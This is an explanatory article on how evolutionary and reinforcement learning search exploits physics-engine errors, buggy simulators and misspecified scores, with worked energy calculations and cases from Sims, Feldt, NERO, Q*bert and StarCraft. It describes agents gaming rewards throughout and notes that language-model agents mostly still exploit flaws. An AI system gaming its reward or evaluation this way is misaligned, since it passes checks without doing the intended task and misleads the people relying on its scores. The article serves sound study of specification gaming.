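# How evolutionary and reinforcement learning search exploits simulators and physics engines

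## What does it mean to exploit a simulator?

A simulator exploit is a high-scoring behaviour that depends on a simulation allowing something its designers did not intend, or something the real system would not allow. A well-known early case comes from *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994), in which the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved creatures made of simulated blocks for tasks such as walking, jumping and swimming, and scored the swimmers by their speed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that some swimmers gained speed by twitching small body parts very quickly. The program that computed their motion accumulated errors when parts moved that fast, and the errors acted as free energy that pushed the creatures through the water at unrealistic speeds. After Sims patched the program, evolution produced creatures that moved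 without breaking the laws of physics.

The creatures twitched because of how this kind of program turns a score into behaviour. Nobody had asked for twitching, and the creatures had no information about where the program's arithmetic was weak.

### From a score to a behaviour

Search here means any procedure, also called an optimizer, that tries many candidates and keeps those that score best. The score is a number, which researchers call fitness in evolutionary search and reward in reinforcement learning.

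An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidates, each stored as data that serves as its genome. In Sims's work, the genome described both a creature's body and the circuitry that moved it. The program builds each creature, tests it in the simulated world for about ten simulated seconds, and computes its fitness. Lehman and colleagues suggest that an obvious fitness measure for a legged robot would be how far it walks before it falls. The program then deletes the low scorers, copies the high scorers, and makes random changes to the copies, sometimes mixing the genomes of two parents. Sims typically kept 300 creatures, let the top fifth survive, and repeated the cycle for 50 to 100 generations. Because the changes are random, only selection directs the search, and it uses a single fitness number for each creature.

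Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error in which actions that lead to more reward become more likely. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a cleaning robot that gets positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The rule by which the robot picks its actions, usually a neural network, is its policy. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected total reward:

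$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the policy $\pi$ chooses in that state, $R$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The formula hides something important in the $\mathbb{E}$. An expectation has to be taken over something, and in this case it is the sequences of states that follow from the policy's actions. In the real world, physics supplies the next state. In training, the simulator does, from its own approximate rule. So there are really two quantities, $J_{\text{sim}}$ and $J_{\text{real}}$, and training in simulation raises only $J_{\text{sim}}$. Any error in the simulator's rule is part of the thing being maximized. A policy that depends on such an error can have a very high $J_{\text{sim}}$ and a dreadful $J_{\text{real}}$. (Sims's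 creatures had no real counterpart to fail in. There the designer's idea of swimming has to do the work of $J_{\text{real}}$.)

### Why anyone trains in an imperfect world

Researchers accept that risk mostly because trial and error needs an enormous number of trials, many of which end badly. One of Sims's runs, with 300 creatures over 100 generations, required about 30,000 trials and took around three hours on a 32-processor computer. Doing the same with physical robots would mean building and testing 30,000 machines. In their survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) give safety, cost and speed as the main reasons for simulating, and note that modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors. Video games attract researchers for similar reasons. They are cheap, often run faster than real time, and have a built-in score.

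Simulators sacrifice some accuracy. A physics engine, the software that computes how simulated bodies move and collide, treats metal limbs as perfectly rigid, although real ones bend. It commonly reduces the contact between two surfaces to a few points. It advances the simulation in short time steps, and shorter steps are more accurate but take more computing. Most robot simulators also leave out the battery, so a simulated motor never weakens as the voltage drops. Aljalbout and colleagues conclude that no simulator is perfect, and warn that a policy can do very well in simulation "simply by abusing modeling inaccuracies and simulator-specific corner cases".

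Engineers call this gap between a policy's performance in simulation and its performance on the real system the reality gap. The survey uses that term for the mismatch between the simulator and reality, and calls the resulting difference in performance the performance gap. The distinction matters because a simulator can be wrong in many ways that don't affect a given policy. According to the survey, successful transfer to a real robot does not require an exact copy of reality.

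Exploits are likely because engineers choose their approximations with ordinary behaviour in mind, while search also tries behaviour that nobody anticipated. The method that Sims first used to compute motion worked well for typical movement, but twitching was atypical. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes the same mechanism in a current system, a neural network that stands in for a physics engine. It finds that reinforcement learning ends up in the region where the simulator is wrong in the policy's favour.

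### What the search has to go on

Selection compares only the swimmers' speed, so a creature that twitches scores the same as one that paddles equally fast. The designer wanted something that looks like swimming, but that wish could affect the program only through the score and the rules of the simulated world. Researchers often say that the twitching creatures cheated, but cheating implies a rule that the cheat knows about, and the system contained no such rule.

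Dharna and colleagues contrast artificial agents with human players. People bring common sense and physical intuition to a game, so they respect many limits that the programmers never wrote down, while an artificial agent is bound only by what the programmers implemented. Designers find this hard to guard against because the missing constraints are usually details that never occurred to them.

Agents built on language models are a partial exception, since their training text contains a lot about what people usually want. Dharna and colleagues conclude that this knowledge mostly does not keep the agents from exploiting flaws.

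### Three kinds of surprise

A search can produce a surprising result for quite different reasons, and a lot of imprecise talk about "AI cheating" comes from confusing them.

**A flaw in the score.** *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm whose task was to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the wrong quantity, the height of the red block's bottom face. Flipping the block upside down also raises that face and is easier than stacking, so the arm flipped it. This exploit doesn't depend on an error in the physics, because a real arm could flip a real block and get the same reward.

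Search can exploit a flaw in the simulated world even when the goal is sensible. In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to design a controller for the cable that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier. The controller had to brake the plane quickly without overstressing the plane, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected a long run, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, which made him suspicious. Lehman and colleagues explain that the controllers produced a force too large for the memory set aside to store it, so the number rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no force or stress and gave a perfect score to a landing that would have killed a real pilot.

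A team led by Antoine Cully wanted a six-legged robot to have many gaits to fall back on after damage. They ran a search in simulation for the fastest gait at every combination of how much of the time each foot touches the ground. The team assumed that no gait could work with all six feet at zero, but the search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This was a valid solution because the robot moved fast without using its feet, and the researchers did not trace the gait to any bug.

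The three results called for different responses. Feldt's result needed a repair to the force calculation, and the Lego result needed a better reward. The elbow gait needed no repair unless the team wanted to rule out walking on elbows.

### Two published ways of sorting the cases

Lehman and colleagues gathered 32 stories from researchers in the field and sorted them into four groups. In the first, "misspecified fitness functions", experimenters asked for something other than what they intended. In the second, "unintended debugging", searches found and used unknown bugs in software or hardware, as with Sims's swimmers and Feldt's aircraft. The third group holds legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations, such as the elbow gait. In the fourth, convergence with biology, searches arrived at something also found in nature. For example, one set of simulated soft robots evolved opposing muscle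 groups and crawled like inchworms.

Dharna and colleagues published their collection of 26 cases in August 2026 as a sequel to the earlier one, which two of them, Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune, had led. Agreement between the two schemes is therefore not independent confirmation. The later paper treats successes separately and divides the failures, which it calls reward hacking, into two overlapping classes. In the first, the agent exploits the reward or score. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but the agent avoids the challenge by using glitches or omissions in its environment.

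These two classes match the first two groups of 2018 fairly well, though "environment" is the broader term. It includes program bugs but also other things, such as the stray radio signals that an evolved circuit picked up from nearby computers when it was supposed to generate its own signal.

Dharna and colleagues acknowledge that the line between the classes is not sharp. They often classify a case by how the researchers fixed it. In one experiment, agents that were supposed to learn combat in the strategy game StarCraft II learned instead to run out of the area where they controlled their units. The game then handed the units to its built-in AI, which played fairly well, and the rewards went up. The researchers repaired the boundary, so the case counts as an exploited environment. If they had instead subtracted reward whenever the built-in AI took over, it would have counted as an exploited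 score. The agents' behaviour is the same in both versions, so the scheme is a reasonable guide to where an engineer might intervene, but it doesn't distinguish two kinds of agent behaviour.

Sometimes a flaw in the fitness function can't be separated from a flaw in the simulator. William Punch and a group of physicists used evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scoring each arrangement with the physicists' own model of the forces between atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space, which is physically impossible but had very low energy in the model. Lehman and colleagues classify this as misspecified fitness. It would fit just as well under unintended debugging, because the score was the physics model's output, so any flaw in the model was also a flaw in the score.

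Researchers disagree even about which surprises are valid. The 2018 collection presents the elbow-walking robot as a legitimate solution, but the 2026 collection calls it an "exploit" and compares it with a simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips.

Krakovna and colleagues avoid some of this trouble by using one broad term, specification gaming, for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. They count the choice of training environment as part of the specification, so the flipped Lego block and the braked aircraft are both specification gaming, though only the aircraft is a simulator exploit. They also point out that whether such behaviour is a failure depends on the purpose of the experiment. Finding a loophole shows the algorithm's power if the experiment tests whether it can maximize a score, but is a failure if somebody wants the blocks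 stacked.

### What the argument is about

Krakovna and colleagues argue that correct specification matters more as algorithms improve, because a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a weaker one would miss. Dharna and colleagues go further and suggest that the usual constraints become less reliable as an optimizer becomes more capable. Writers who worry about advanced AI conclude that, under strong enough search, even a hypothetical flaw in an objective or a model is likely to matter.

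Powerful optimizers have also done what their makers wanted. Aljalbout and colleagues list four-legged robots that learned to cross difficult terrain and drones that beat human champions at racing, both trained in simulation. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo shocked experts with an unconventional move that turned out to be excellent. Both sides accept that exploits happen, but they disagree about how far one can predict, knowing that a flaw exists and the optimizer is strong, that the optimizer will end up using the flaw.

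## How do numerical and collision errors become usable energy?

A simulated creature can sometimes get more energy out of a movement than it puts in, which a real animal can't do. The exact equations of motion conserve energy, but a physics engine solves them only approximately, usually without separately checking that energy is conserved. If the error adds energy when a creature moves in a particular way, the creature can use that energy to gain speed or height, and a search that rewards either will favour that movement.

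### One update of a physics engine

At every time step, an engine adds up the forces on each body, such as gravity, the pull of muscles or motors, drag from water, and the forces that hold joints together. It divides the total by the body's mass to get its acceleration, then uses that to calculate the body's position and velocity one time step later, which is called integration. Collision detection then compares the shapes in their new positions and lists the pairs that touch or overlap. Finally, collision response pushes the bodies in each pair apart. Some engines do this with a spring-like force that grows with the depth of the overlap. Others apply a sudden change of velocity, called an impulse, or solve for a set of contact forces that would keep all the bodies apart at once.

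Errors at any of these stages can add energy to the system. In the force stage, a simple engine calculates each force once, at the start of the step, and holds it constant. Suppose drag from water decelerates a moving part at $\gamma$ times its speed. Over a step of length $h$, the engine multiplies the part's speed by $1 - h\gamma$. For a big, heavy part, $h\gamma$ is small, and the part slows down as it should. For a tiny part with a lot of surface and little mass, $h\gamma$ might be 2.5. That part ends the step moving backwards at one and a half times its old speed, so drag has more than doubled its kinetic energy.

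The engine checks for collisions only at the end of each time step, so a fast body can be well inside the floor before the engine detects contact. (A related fault let agents in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment push ramps through walls.) Collision detection adds no energy directly, but the collision response then has to push the body out, and that push can be far larger than the body's own motion would have produced. Integration errors can also add energy, as the next part explains.

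### Why fast twitching pays

The simplest method of integration is explicit Euler. It takes the velocity and acceleration at the start of the step and assumes that both stay the same until the end:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h\,v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n + h\,a_n$$

Now take a part that swings back and forth, such as a flipper on a springy joint. Its acceleration always points back towards the middle, $a = -\omega^2 x$, where $\omega$ is the frequency in radians per second. (One full swing per second is about 6.3 rad/s.) Its energy per kilogram is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}v^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\omega^2 x^2$. Putting the two Euler updates into that expression makes the cross terms cancel, which leaves

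$$E_{n+1} = (1 + h^2\omega^2)\,E_n$$

So the energy grows at every step. On a graph of $v$ against $\omega x$, the true motion follows a circle, and a larger circle means more energy. Explicit Euler moves along the tangent instead of the curve, so each step ends outside the circle, at a higher energy.

With a step of 0.01 s, a part that moves at 1 rad/s gains about 1% in a second, which nobody would notice. At 10 rad/s it gains about 170%. The gain over a fixed time grows roughly as $e^{h\omega^2 T}$, with the frequency squared in the exponent, so things get out of hand quickly:

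| Frequency | Energy after 1 s, step of 0.01 s | Energy after 1 s, step of 0.001 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 rad/s | × 1.01 | × 1.001 |
| 10 rad/s | × 2.7 | × 1.1 |
| 20 rad/s | × 50 | × 1.5 |
| 30 rad/s | × 5,500 | × 2.5 |

The last row is a little under five swings per second, which is fast for a flipper but not absurd.

This calculation leaves out drag, which can hide the integrator's error from a designer who tests only slow swimming. With drag, the average factor per step becomes $1 - h\gamma + h^2\omega^2$, so the part gains net energy only if $h\omega^2$ is greater than $\gamma$. With a step of 0.01 s and $\gamma$ equal to 1 per second, the threshold is 10 rad/s. Swimming below this threshold looks plausible because drag removes the false energy faster than Euler integration adds it, but above it the creature gains net energy from every twitch.

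Shortening the time step reduces the energy gain, but taking ten times as many steps requires about ten times as much computing. A fix that takes much less computing is to update the velocity first and then use the new velocity to move the body. The energy of the swinging part then varies slightly within each swing but doesn't drift, as long as $h\omega$ stays below 2.

The Euler error at 10 rad/s is one part in a hundred at every step, and it would be just as large on a computer that stored infinitely many digits. This makes it different from rounding error, although people often describe this sort of exploit that way. Rounding happens because a computer stores a limited number of digits, and in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic it changes a number by about one part in $10^{16}$.

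### How a collision pays

Suppose a 1 kg body reaches the ground at 2 m/s, with 2 J of kinetic energy, at the start of a 0.01 s time step. The body doesn't overlap the ground yet, so the engine applies no contact force and moves it 2 cm below the surface. The engine detects the overlap only after this move.

The contact spring in this engine has a stiffness of 50,000 N/m, so an overlap of 0.02 m produces a force of 1,000 N. The engine applies that force for the whole of the next step. A force of 1,000 N acting for 0.01 s changes the velocity of a 1 kg body by 10 m/s. The body was moving down at 2 m/s, so it leaves at 8 m/s upwards, and its kinetic energy is now 32 J. (Gravity would take off about 0.1 m/s, which makes no difference here. The calculation also assumes the better order of updates, with velocity first. Under explicit Euler the body would sink further before it turned round, and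 would leave at 28 m/s.)

The extra 30 J comes from two sources. A spring of this stiffness stores 10 J when compressed by 2 cm, but the simulator moved the body there without doing the work of compressing the spring. The other 20 J comes from holding the force at its maximum, whereas the force from a real spring falls to zero as the body rises out of it.

Physically, the ground would have stopped this body about 9 mm down and the whole bounce would have lasted about 14 ms, but the engine advanced in steps of 10 ms.

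With a step of 0.001 s, the engine first detects the body 2 mm deep and pushes with 100 N. The force builds over a dozen or so steps, stops the body about 9 mm down, and sends it back at 2.001 m/s, so almost none of the speed gain remains. The gain shrinks so quickly because the first push changes the body's velocity by $kvh^2/m$, where $k$ is the spring stiffness, $v$ the impact speed, $h$ the step and $m$ the mass. When the step is a tenth as long, the body gets a tenth as deep before the engine pushes back, and that first push lasts a tenth as long, so the change in velocity is a hundred times smaller.

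The 32 J figure is the worst case for that fall, which occurs when the body touches down exactly at the start of a step. If the body touches down later in the step, it has sunk less deeply when the engine detects the contact. Some landings give back 4 or 5 J, and about one in five loses energy. Averaged over all possible moments of contact, the body leaves with about 11 J. With the 0.001 s step, the result is always within about 1.5% of the correct 2 J.

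A dropped stone can't control when it makes contact, but evolution can tune how a creature uses its muscles, because controllers that happen to produce well-timed contacts score higher and leave more copies. A search can therefore get more energy out of an engine's errors than the average error suggests.

### Sims's swimmers and jumpers

The twitching swimmers closely fit the pattern of integration error, because Lehman and colleagues report that Sims's simulator at first used the Euler method. Sims co-wrote that collection, so the account is first-hand, although it appeared 24 years after the event.

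Two features of Sims's system may explain why the parts that twitched were small, which isn't obvious from the Euler formula. A joint's maximum strength depended on the largest cross-section of the two parts it connected, so a small part attached to a large one could get a very strong muscle for its weight and reverse direction very fast. The water also resisted each moving surface in proportion to its area. Small parts have a lot of area for their mass, and a crudely calculated drag force starts to speed things up when that ratio is high. Either effect would favour small parts, but it is unclear which mattered more.

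Drag also turned the false energy into travel. A creature's muscles can't move its centre of mass unless it pushes against something outside itself, and in Sims's simulation it could push only against the water, through drag on its surfaces. A part that moves faster than its muscle could really drive it gets a bigger push from the water.

The engine that Sims described in print in 1994 used a Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg method instead of Euler's. This method samples the acceleration at several points within each step, estimates the error, and shortens the step when the error is too large. Sims typically needed only one to five steps for each thirtieth of a second, so most steps were no shorter than the 0.01 s in the examples above, and the improvement came from the method. For comparison, under the standard fourth-order Runge–Kutta method with a step of 0.01 s, a part swinging at 10 rad/s loses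 about one 70-millionth of its energy per step, so the error gives a creature no energy to swim with.

Lehman and colleagues describe how some of Sims's creatures jumped by striking the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way, which triggered an error in the collision code and popped them into the air "like impossibly-strong grasshoppers". The exact error isn't on record. Equal and opposite forces between the two parts could not lift the creature unless one of them also pushed against the ground. So either the forces were unequal, or the collision released false energy that drove one part down against the ground.

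Sims patched both faults. The published engine has several features that would block such errors, whether or not Sims added them for that purpose. It went back and shortened a time step when a new overlap would have exceeded a set tolerance, which reduces the collision error at its source. It used impulses for fast impacts and contact springs only for slow ones, so hard landings never compressed a stiff spring. It also ran a short test on each new creature and discarded any whose parts stayed stuck inside one another, since the overlap would act something like a compressed spring from the start.

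Some of the surprising bursts of speed in these experiments came from correctly simulated physics. For example, some of Sims's land creatures grew tall and fell over. Sims's web page still links to a video with "Virtual Creature Bloopers", outtakes of the creatures cheating in unexpected ways.

Sims concluded in 1994 that bugs that leak energy, and even round-off errors, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". Sims called this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a physics program, but not necessarily a practical one. "Inevitably" is stronger than the evidence allows, because Sims knew about the bugs that the creatures had found, but a bug that none of them found would have left no trace. The worked examples make the warning more plausible for energy leaks than for bugs in general. The Euler leak grows smoothly with frequency, so a creature that twitches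 slightly faster than its parents scores slightly better, and selection can move from ordinary paddling to full exploitation in small steps. Evolution also found the corner-striking jump, although that required a more specific coincidence.

### Soft robots with a coarser time step

In both of Sims's cases, the engine set the time step independently of the creatures' bodies. Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots made of many small cells in a simulator where the time step depended on the robot's body.

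Lehman and colleagues explain that the simulator reduced computing time by adjusting the time step to each robot's estimated stability. It treated robots with more cells as less stable, so it gave them shorter steps and gave robots with fewer cells longer ones. Evolution could therefore change the accuracy of the physics by changing the number of cells in a robot's body, which would not be a problem if a person had chosen the robots.

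The robots evolved to have just a few cells, and the simulator used a long time step for robots that small. Their lowest cells could therefore sink into the ground between updates without the engine detecting a collision. When the engine did detect the overlap, it applied an upward force to correct it, which gave the robots free energy. They vibrated against the floor and drifted across it quickly.

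This is the same collision error as in the worked example, but selection now acts on the step length. In that example the kick grows with the square of the step, so a robot that doubles its time step gets four times the kick at the same landing speed. Shedding cells would normally make a robot travel poorly because it has less body to push with, but the energy gained from the collision error more than made up for this.

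The team increased the damping on ground contact so that the floor absorbed more energy from each impact. They also raised the minimum robot size, which prevented the longest time steps, and adjusted the time-step calculation to reduce how far cells could sink. Only the last change fixes the rule that caused the problem. The size limit excludes the bodies that exploited the rule, which is quick to do but works only as long as the exploit needs a small body.

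### The aircraft brake

The programs evolved in Robert Feldt's experiment had to get rid of a lot of energy rather than gain it, and a fault in the simulator let them do so without penalty. Lehman and colleagues give the familiar explanation, that a force grew too large for the computer's memory and rolled over to zero. Feldt explains the arithmetic differently in his own papers, and his account is probably correct.

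In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998), an evolved program controls the brakes that stop a landing aircraft. The aircraft lands on a runway (a carrier in the later retelling) and hooks a cable, which pulls tape off two drums. The program sets the brake pressure on the drums every 10 m. The aircraft weigh between 4 and 25 tonnes and arrive at 30 to 100 m/s, with up to 88 million joules of kinetic energy. The program must stop the aircraft near a target distance and always within 335 m. It must also not load the cable with more than 360 kN, slow the pilot at more than 2.8 g, or exceed the structural limit of the airframe. The simulator gives penalty points for failing any of these requirements, so a perfect program would score zero.

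If the best possible score under that scheme is no penalties, anything that stops the simulator from detecting a failure counts as success.

*Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (Feldt, 2002) describes programs that returned "not a number", or NaN, at a crucial point in the simulation. A computer produces NaN when a calculation has no defined answer, such as zero divided by zero. The simulator did not handle it properly, and the programs reached their goal without using any energy.

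Feldt doesn't give the faulty line of code, but the standard rules for NaN suggest how it could have worked. Under those rules, any test of whether NaN is greater or smaller than a number is false. If the simulator added a penalty only when the cable force was greater than 360,000 N, a force of NaN would add no penalty. If the NaN then spread into the aircraft's speed and position, as it usually does, the test for running past 335 m would also be false.

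The explanation that the force rolled over to zero is harder to fit to the facts. Whole numbers in a computer wrap round when they get too big, but Feldt's programs used floating-point numbers, which go to infinity. A brake force of zero would also have left the aircraft moving at full speed past the 335 m limit, which carried a heavy penalty. Overflow may still have played a part, because subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN ("not a number"). Both accounts are firsthand, since Feldt is an author of each, but the 2002 one dates from about five years after the experiment and the other from about twenty.

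The trick was so effective that every program in the population soon used it. The fault was easy to see once Feldt traced a single simulated landing. Feldt notes that a human had to identify it, because the evolutionary run made clear only that something was wrong. Feldt then corrected the fault, checked the rest of the simulator for similar faults, and restarted the experiment.

The published results show why a quick perfect score should have raised suspicion. Feldt evolved 80 programs and tested each on 10,000 simulated landings. The best program failed 392 times, and the average program failed about 1,300 times.

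The fault also threatened the purpose of the work. Feldt wanted many different programs for the same job so that a majority vote could correct the mistakes of any one of them. Voting cannot correct a mistake that all the programs share, and every program had learned from the same simulator. The 1998 paper therefore warns that the evaluation environment must be free from errors, and calls that environment a single point of failure.

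### Engines bought off the shelf

Sims wrote a physics program for the purpose, and Feldt adapted an existing one from his own department. Early experience gave little reason to expect fewer exploitable errors in a commercial engine with many users.

Tim Taylor and Colm Massey rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and 2000 on ordinary PCs, using a commercial engine called MathEngine. They worked for the company that made it, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate its faults. In their 2001 paper, *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, they report that evolution kept producing creatures whose movements involved forces and speeds too great for the engine to handle at its time step. That step was usually 0.05 s, five times as long as in the worked examples. A body moving at 2 m/s covers 10 cm in that time.

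MathEngine solved for the forces that would hold joints together and keep bodies apart, rather than using simple contact springs. It then applied Baumgarte stabilization, which feeds part of any remaining position error back into the motion. This correction can also add energy. To remove a fifth of a 2 cm overlap in a 0.01 s step, an engine gives the body a velocity of 0.4 m/s, even if the body was at rest.

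In the bad cases, the solver failed to find an answer. Numerical errors built up, the engine produced wrong velocities, and the creature "exploded", with its parts flying off in random directions. Limiting the forces on the joints did not fully prevent this, so Taylor and Massey added two checks. The engine issued warnings when it was close to failure, and they stopped simulating any creature that triggered too many. They also watched for impossible speeds and stopped any creature that had already exploded.

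A shorter time step would have made the simulation more stable but slower. A typical run already took 4 to 8 hours on one PC. If calculating the physics took most of that time, a step ten times shorter would have extended the run to roughly two to three days.

Taylor and Massey found the next version of MathEngine much more stable, but they still found weak spots in both it and a rival engine, Havok. They concluded that an evolutionary search will "almost inevitably" run into such weaknesses, and that any system of this kind will probably need stability checks whichever engine it uses. Their wording is close to Sims's, but they made the more modest claim that creatures run into bugs, not that they exploit them. They described the explosions mainly as a nuisance, and their checks also left an exploding creature little chance to benefit.

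Evolving robots did exploit a little-known bug in Torque, another commercial game engine. In NERO, a video game finished in 2005, players trained robots that evolved while the game was running, and could put up walls so that the robots would learn to go round them. Lehman and colleagues report that the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that used the bug to walk straight up a vertical wall and over it. Once the developers had fixed the bug, the robots went round the walls.

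*Design of a Physics Abstraction Layer* (Boeing, 2009), a thesis on evolving controllers for walking and underwater robots, contains the most systematic test of physics engines from this period. Boeing ran thirteen engines through the same benchmarks for friction, bouncing, collision detection and response, and the solvers that hold joints together. No engine performed adequately on all of them.

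## When is an unexpected solution an exploit and when is it a valid answer?

A creature that swims by exploiting integration errors or bounces by exploiting contact errors would fail in real water or on a real floor. This suggests testing any surprising solution by asking whether the behaviour would earn the same high score on the real system, and whether the people who set the task would still want it there.

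The real system is whatever the result is for, such as a physical robot, a molecule, or a game as people play it. Sims did not plan to build the evolved creatures, so the test for them has to use the world that Sims was trying to simulate. Deciding what that world is like takes some judgement, and so does deciding what people want. But the verdict at least depends on the behaviour itself, whereas Dharna and colleagues often go by how somebody later repaired the experiment.

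### Behaviour that would work but that nobody wanted

Lehman and colleagues recount that in early attempts to evolve walkers, Sims scored each creature by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for legs or snake-like crawling, but the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over at the start of the trial. Some also somersaulted, which carried them further.

Sims's tall creatures could score well by falling over, without any error in the physics engine. A 10 m pole that topples about its foot moves its centre 5 m sideways, which averages 0.5 m/s over ten seconds without any muscles. A pole twice as tall scores twice as much. The creatures did not have to supply the energy for the fall, because every trial began with them already upright and the score ignored the work of standing them up. A real tower would fall the same way, but only once, and Sims wanted creatures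 that keep moving. He therefore let each creature collapse before the measurement began.

Peter Krcah, who used a different simulator, encountered two cheats in a row. Krcah wanted creatures that jump, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This mostly produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. Occasionally it produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still.

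Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, so a tower that stood still would score nothing. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall, and their jumps scored nearly ten times better. Krcah watched them and saw a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first while the foot swung up.

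Growing taller raises both scores. The centre of a uniform standing pole is at half the pole's length, while the foot of an upturned pole is at nearly the full length, so adding length raised the repaired score about twice as much as the original. A better score would have been the clearance under whichever part of the body is lowest at each moment, because both cheats would have scored close to zero on it.

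An evolved lens system met its formal specification and performed twice as well as two families of designs that earlier researchers had identified as probably optimal. However, one of its lenses was more than 20 m thick, because nobody had thought to limit the thickness.

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark of small battles in StarCraft II, a separate agent controls each unit of an army. The designers rewarded the agents for damaging enemy units' bodies or shields, but units of one race, the Protoss, regrow their shields. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the work, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents stopped finishing off these enemies and instead let their shields recover, then shot at them again. Shield regrowth is a normal part of StarCraft II, so the agents were using the game as its makers designed it, but they weren't winning battles.

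Better physics would not have prevented any of this. A perfect simulator would have let the towers fall and the shields regrow.

### Behaviour that depends on a broken rule

William Punch's search produced an exploit when it put all the carbon atoms at one point, which no laboratory could do. The physicists had hoped for something like a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon atoms.

The physicists' model of the forces between atoms was well vetted, according to Lehman and colleagues. But people presumably vetted it on arrangements a chemist might consider, which is little evidence that it works for arrangements no chemist would propose. The physicists patched the model to forbid stacked atoms and ran the search again. The new results also had very low energy but broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration, so nobody found out how many more such gaps the model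 had.

NERO's wall-walking robots lived only in a video game. There the real system is the game that the developers meant to build, in which a wall stops a robot, and by that standard the wiggle fails. (If the developers had liked the effect, they could have kept it, and wall-walking would have become a feature.)

The StarCraft agents that left the fighting to the game's built-in AI also used an exploit. They crossed a boundary that came from how the researchers had connected them to the game. Without that boundary, running away would not have handed the fighting to the built-in AI.

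Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, recalls that the team thought the rising rewards meant the agents were learning to fight, and realised this was wrong only when they looked at the agents' behaviour.

### When the program is the real system

The solutions found in the Atari game Q\*bert are harder to classify. A team at the University of Freiburg applied a simple evolutionary algorithm to the game, and the algorithm found two bugs. In the one that was already known, the player's character lures an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it and scores points for the kill, but the game doesn't count the character's own death as a lost life. The agent could repeat this until the trial ended at its limit of 100,000 frames.

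The other bug was previously unknown, even to the original developers of Q\*bert, who had worked on a different version. If the agent completed the first level by a particular sequence of moves, the game didn't go on to the next level. Instead, the platforms started to blink, and the agent gained a huge number of points while moving around with no apparent aim. The game's counter stops at 99,999, so it rolled over many times. The best published score rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million.

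This behaviour seems to work on the real system, since the Freiburg agent was playing the game itself and not a model of it. If the fault is in the game's code, as it appears to be, a person who knew the right moves could use it too. The solution is valid if the goal is only the highest possible score. But researchers use Atari games mainly to compare how well algorithms learn to play, and for that purpose the score is misleading, because it would make the agent look forty times better than the previous player.

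So the Q\*bert solution counts as an exploit because the game's designers didn't intend it, not because it would fail in reality. The same goes for a program that a student entered in a 1997 class tournament at the University of Texas at Austin. The game was five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. The evolved player opened with a move to a square extremely far away, and the opposing programs expanded their representation of the board to include it, ran out of memory and crashed. The program won many real matches this way.

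### Surprises that pass

In one experiment, researchers used MAP-Elites, the search method that produced the elbow-walking robot, to look for ways a robot arm could move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to do little more than push the box around.

The search found a way for the arm to pick up the box. The arm pushed the box towards its own base and then swept its gripper quickly across the table. The impact forced the fingers apart, and they closed around the box. After that the arm could carry the box to a wide range of positions.

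Lehman and colleagues classify this case as a bug, presumably because the arm undid something the experimenters had set up. But a real arm could do the same thing, as long as its fingers give way under the blow and then press back. The solution is a good answer if the aim is to move the box. It is a problem only for someone who wants to know what an arm can do without grasping.

Behaviour that evolves in a buggy simulator does not necessarily exploit the bug. In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving controllers that moved a simulated arm to a target in mid-air, and after they changed the simulator, evolution took five times as long. The change had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor, which made the task harder. The evolved controllers still got the arm to its targets by turning the elbow slowly away from the target and then whipping it back, so that inertia swung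 the whole robot round.

Whether a real arm with a dead motor could do this depends on friction. In a joint with no friction, the slow and fast swings would cancel out, and the arm would end up facing the way it started. The method needs enough friction to hold the base still during the slow swing, but little enough that the base turns during the fast one. It would therefore transfer to a real arm only if the simulated friction was close to the real friction.

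The elbow gait has a stronger case than most for being a valid answer, because Antoine Cully's team built a real-world check into its method. A damaged robot tried some of the simulated gaits on a real floor and, in under two minutes, settled on one that still worked. If the elbow gait had worked only in simulation, such a trial would have shown that. The team also had a reason to want odd gaits, since a robot with broken feet may have no better option.

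Dharna and colleagues compare the elbow gait with that of a humanoid that slides on its hips. The standard version of the humanoid's task ends a trial when the torso drops below a certain height, which enforces the upright walking that most people who train humanoids want. Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed that limit to see which gaits would turn up. With nothing in the task to rule out sliding, the humanoid fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. The comparison with the elbow gait is fair, but it doesn't make either gait a cheat, because the researchers in both experiments were deliberately looking for variety.

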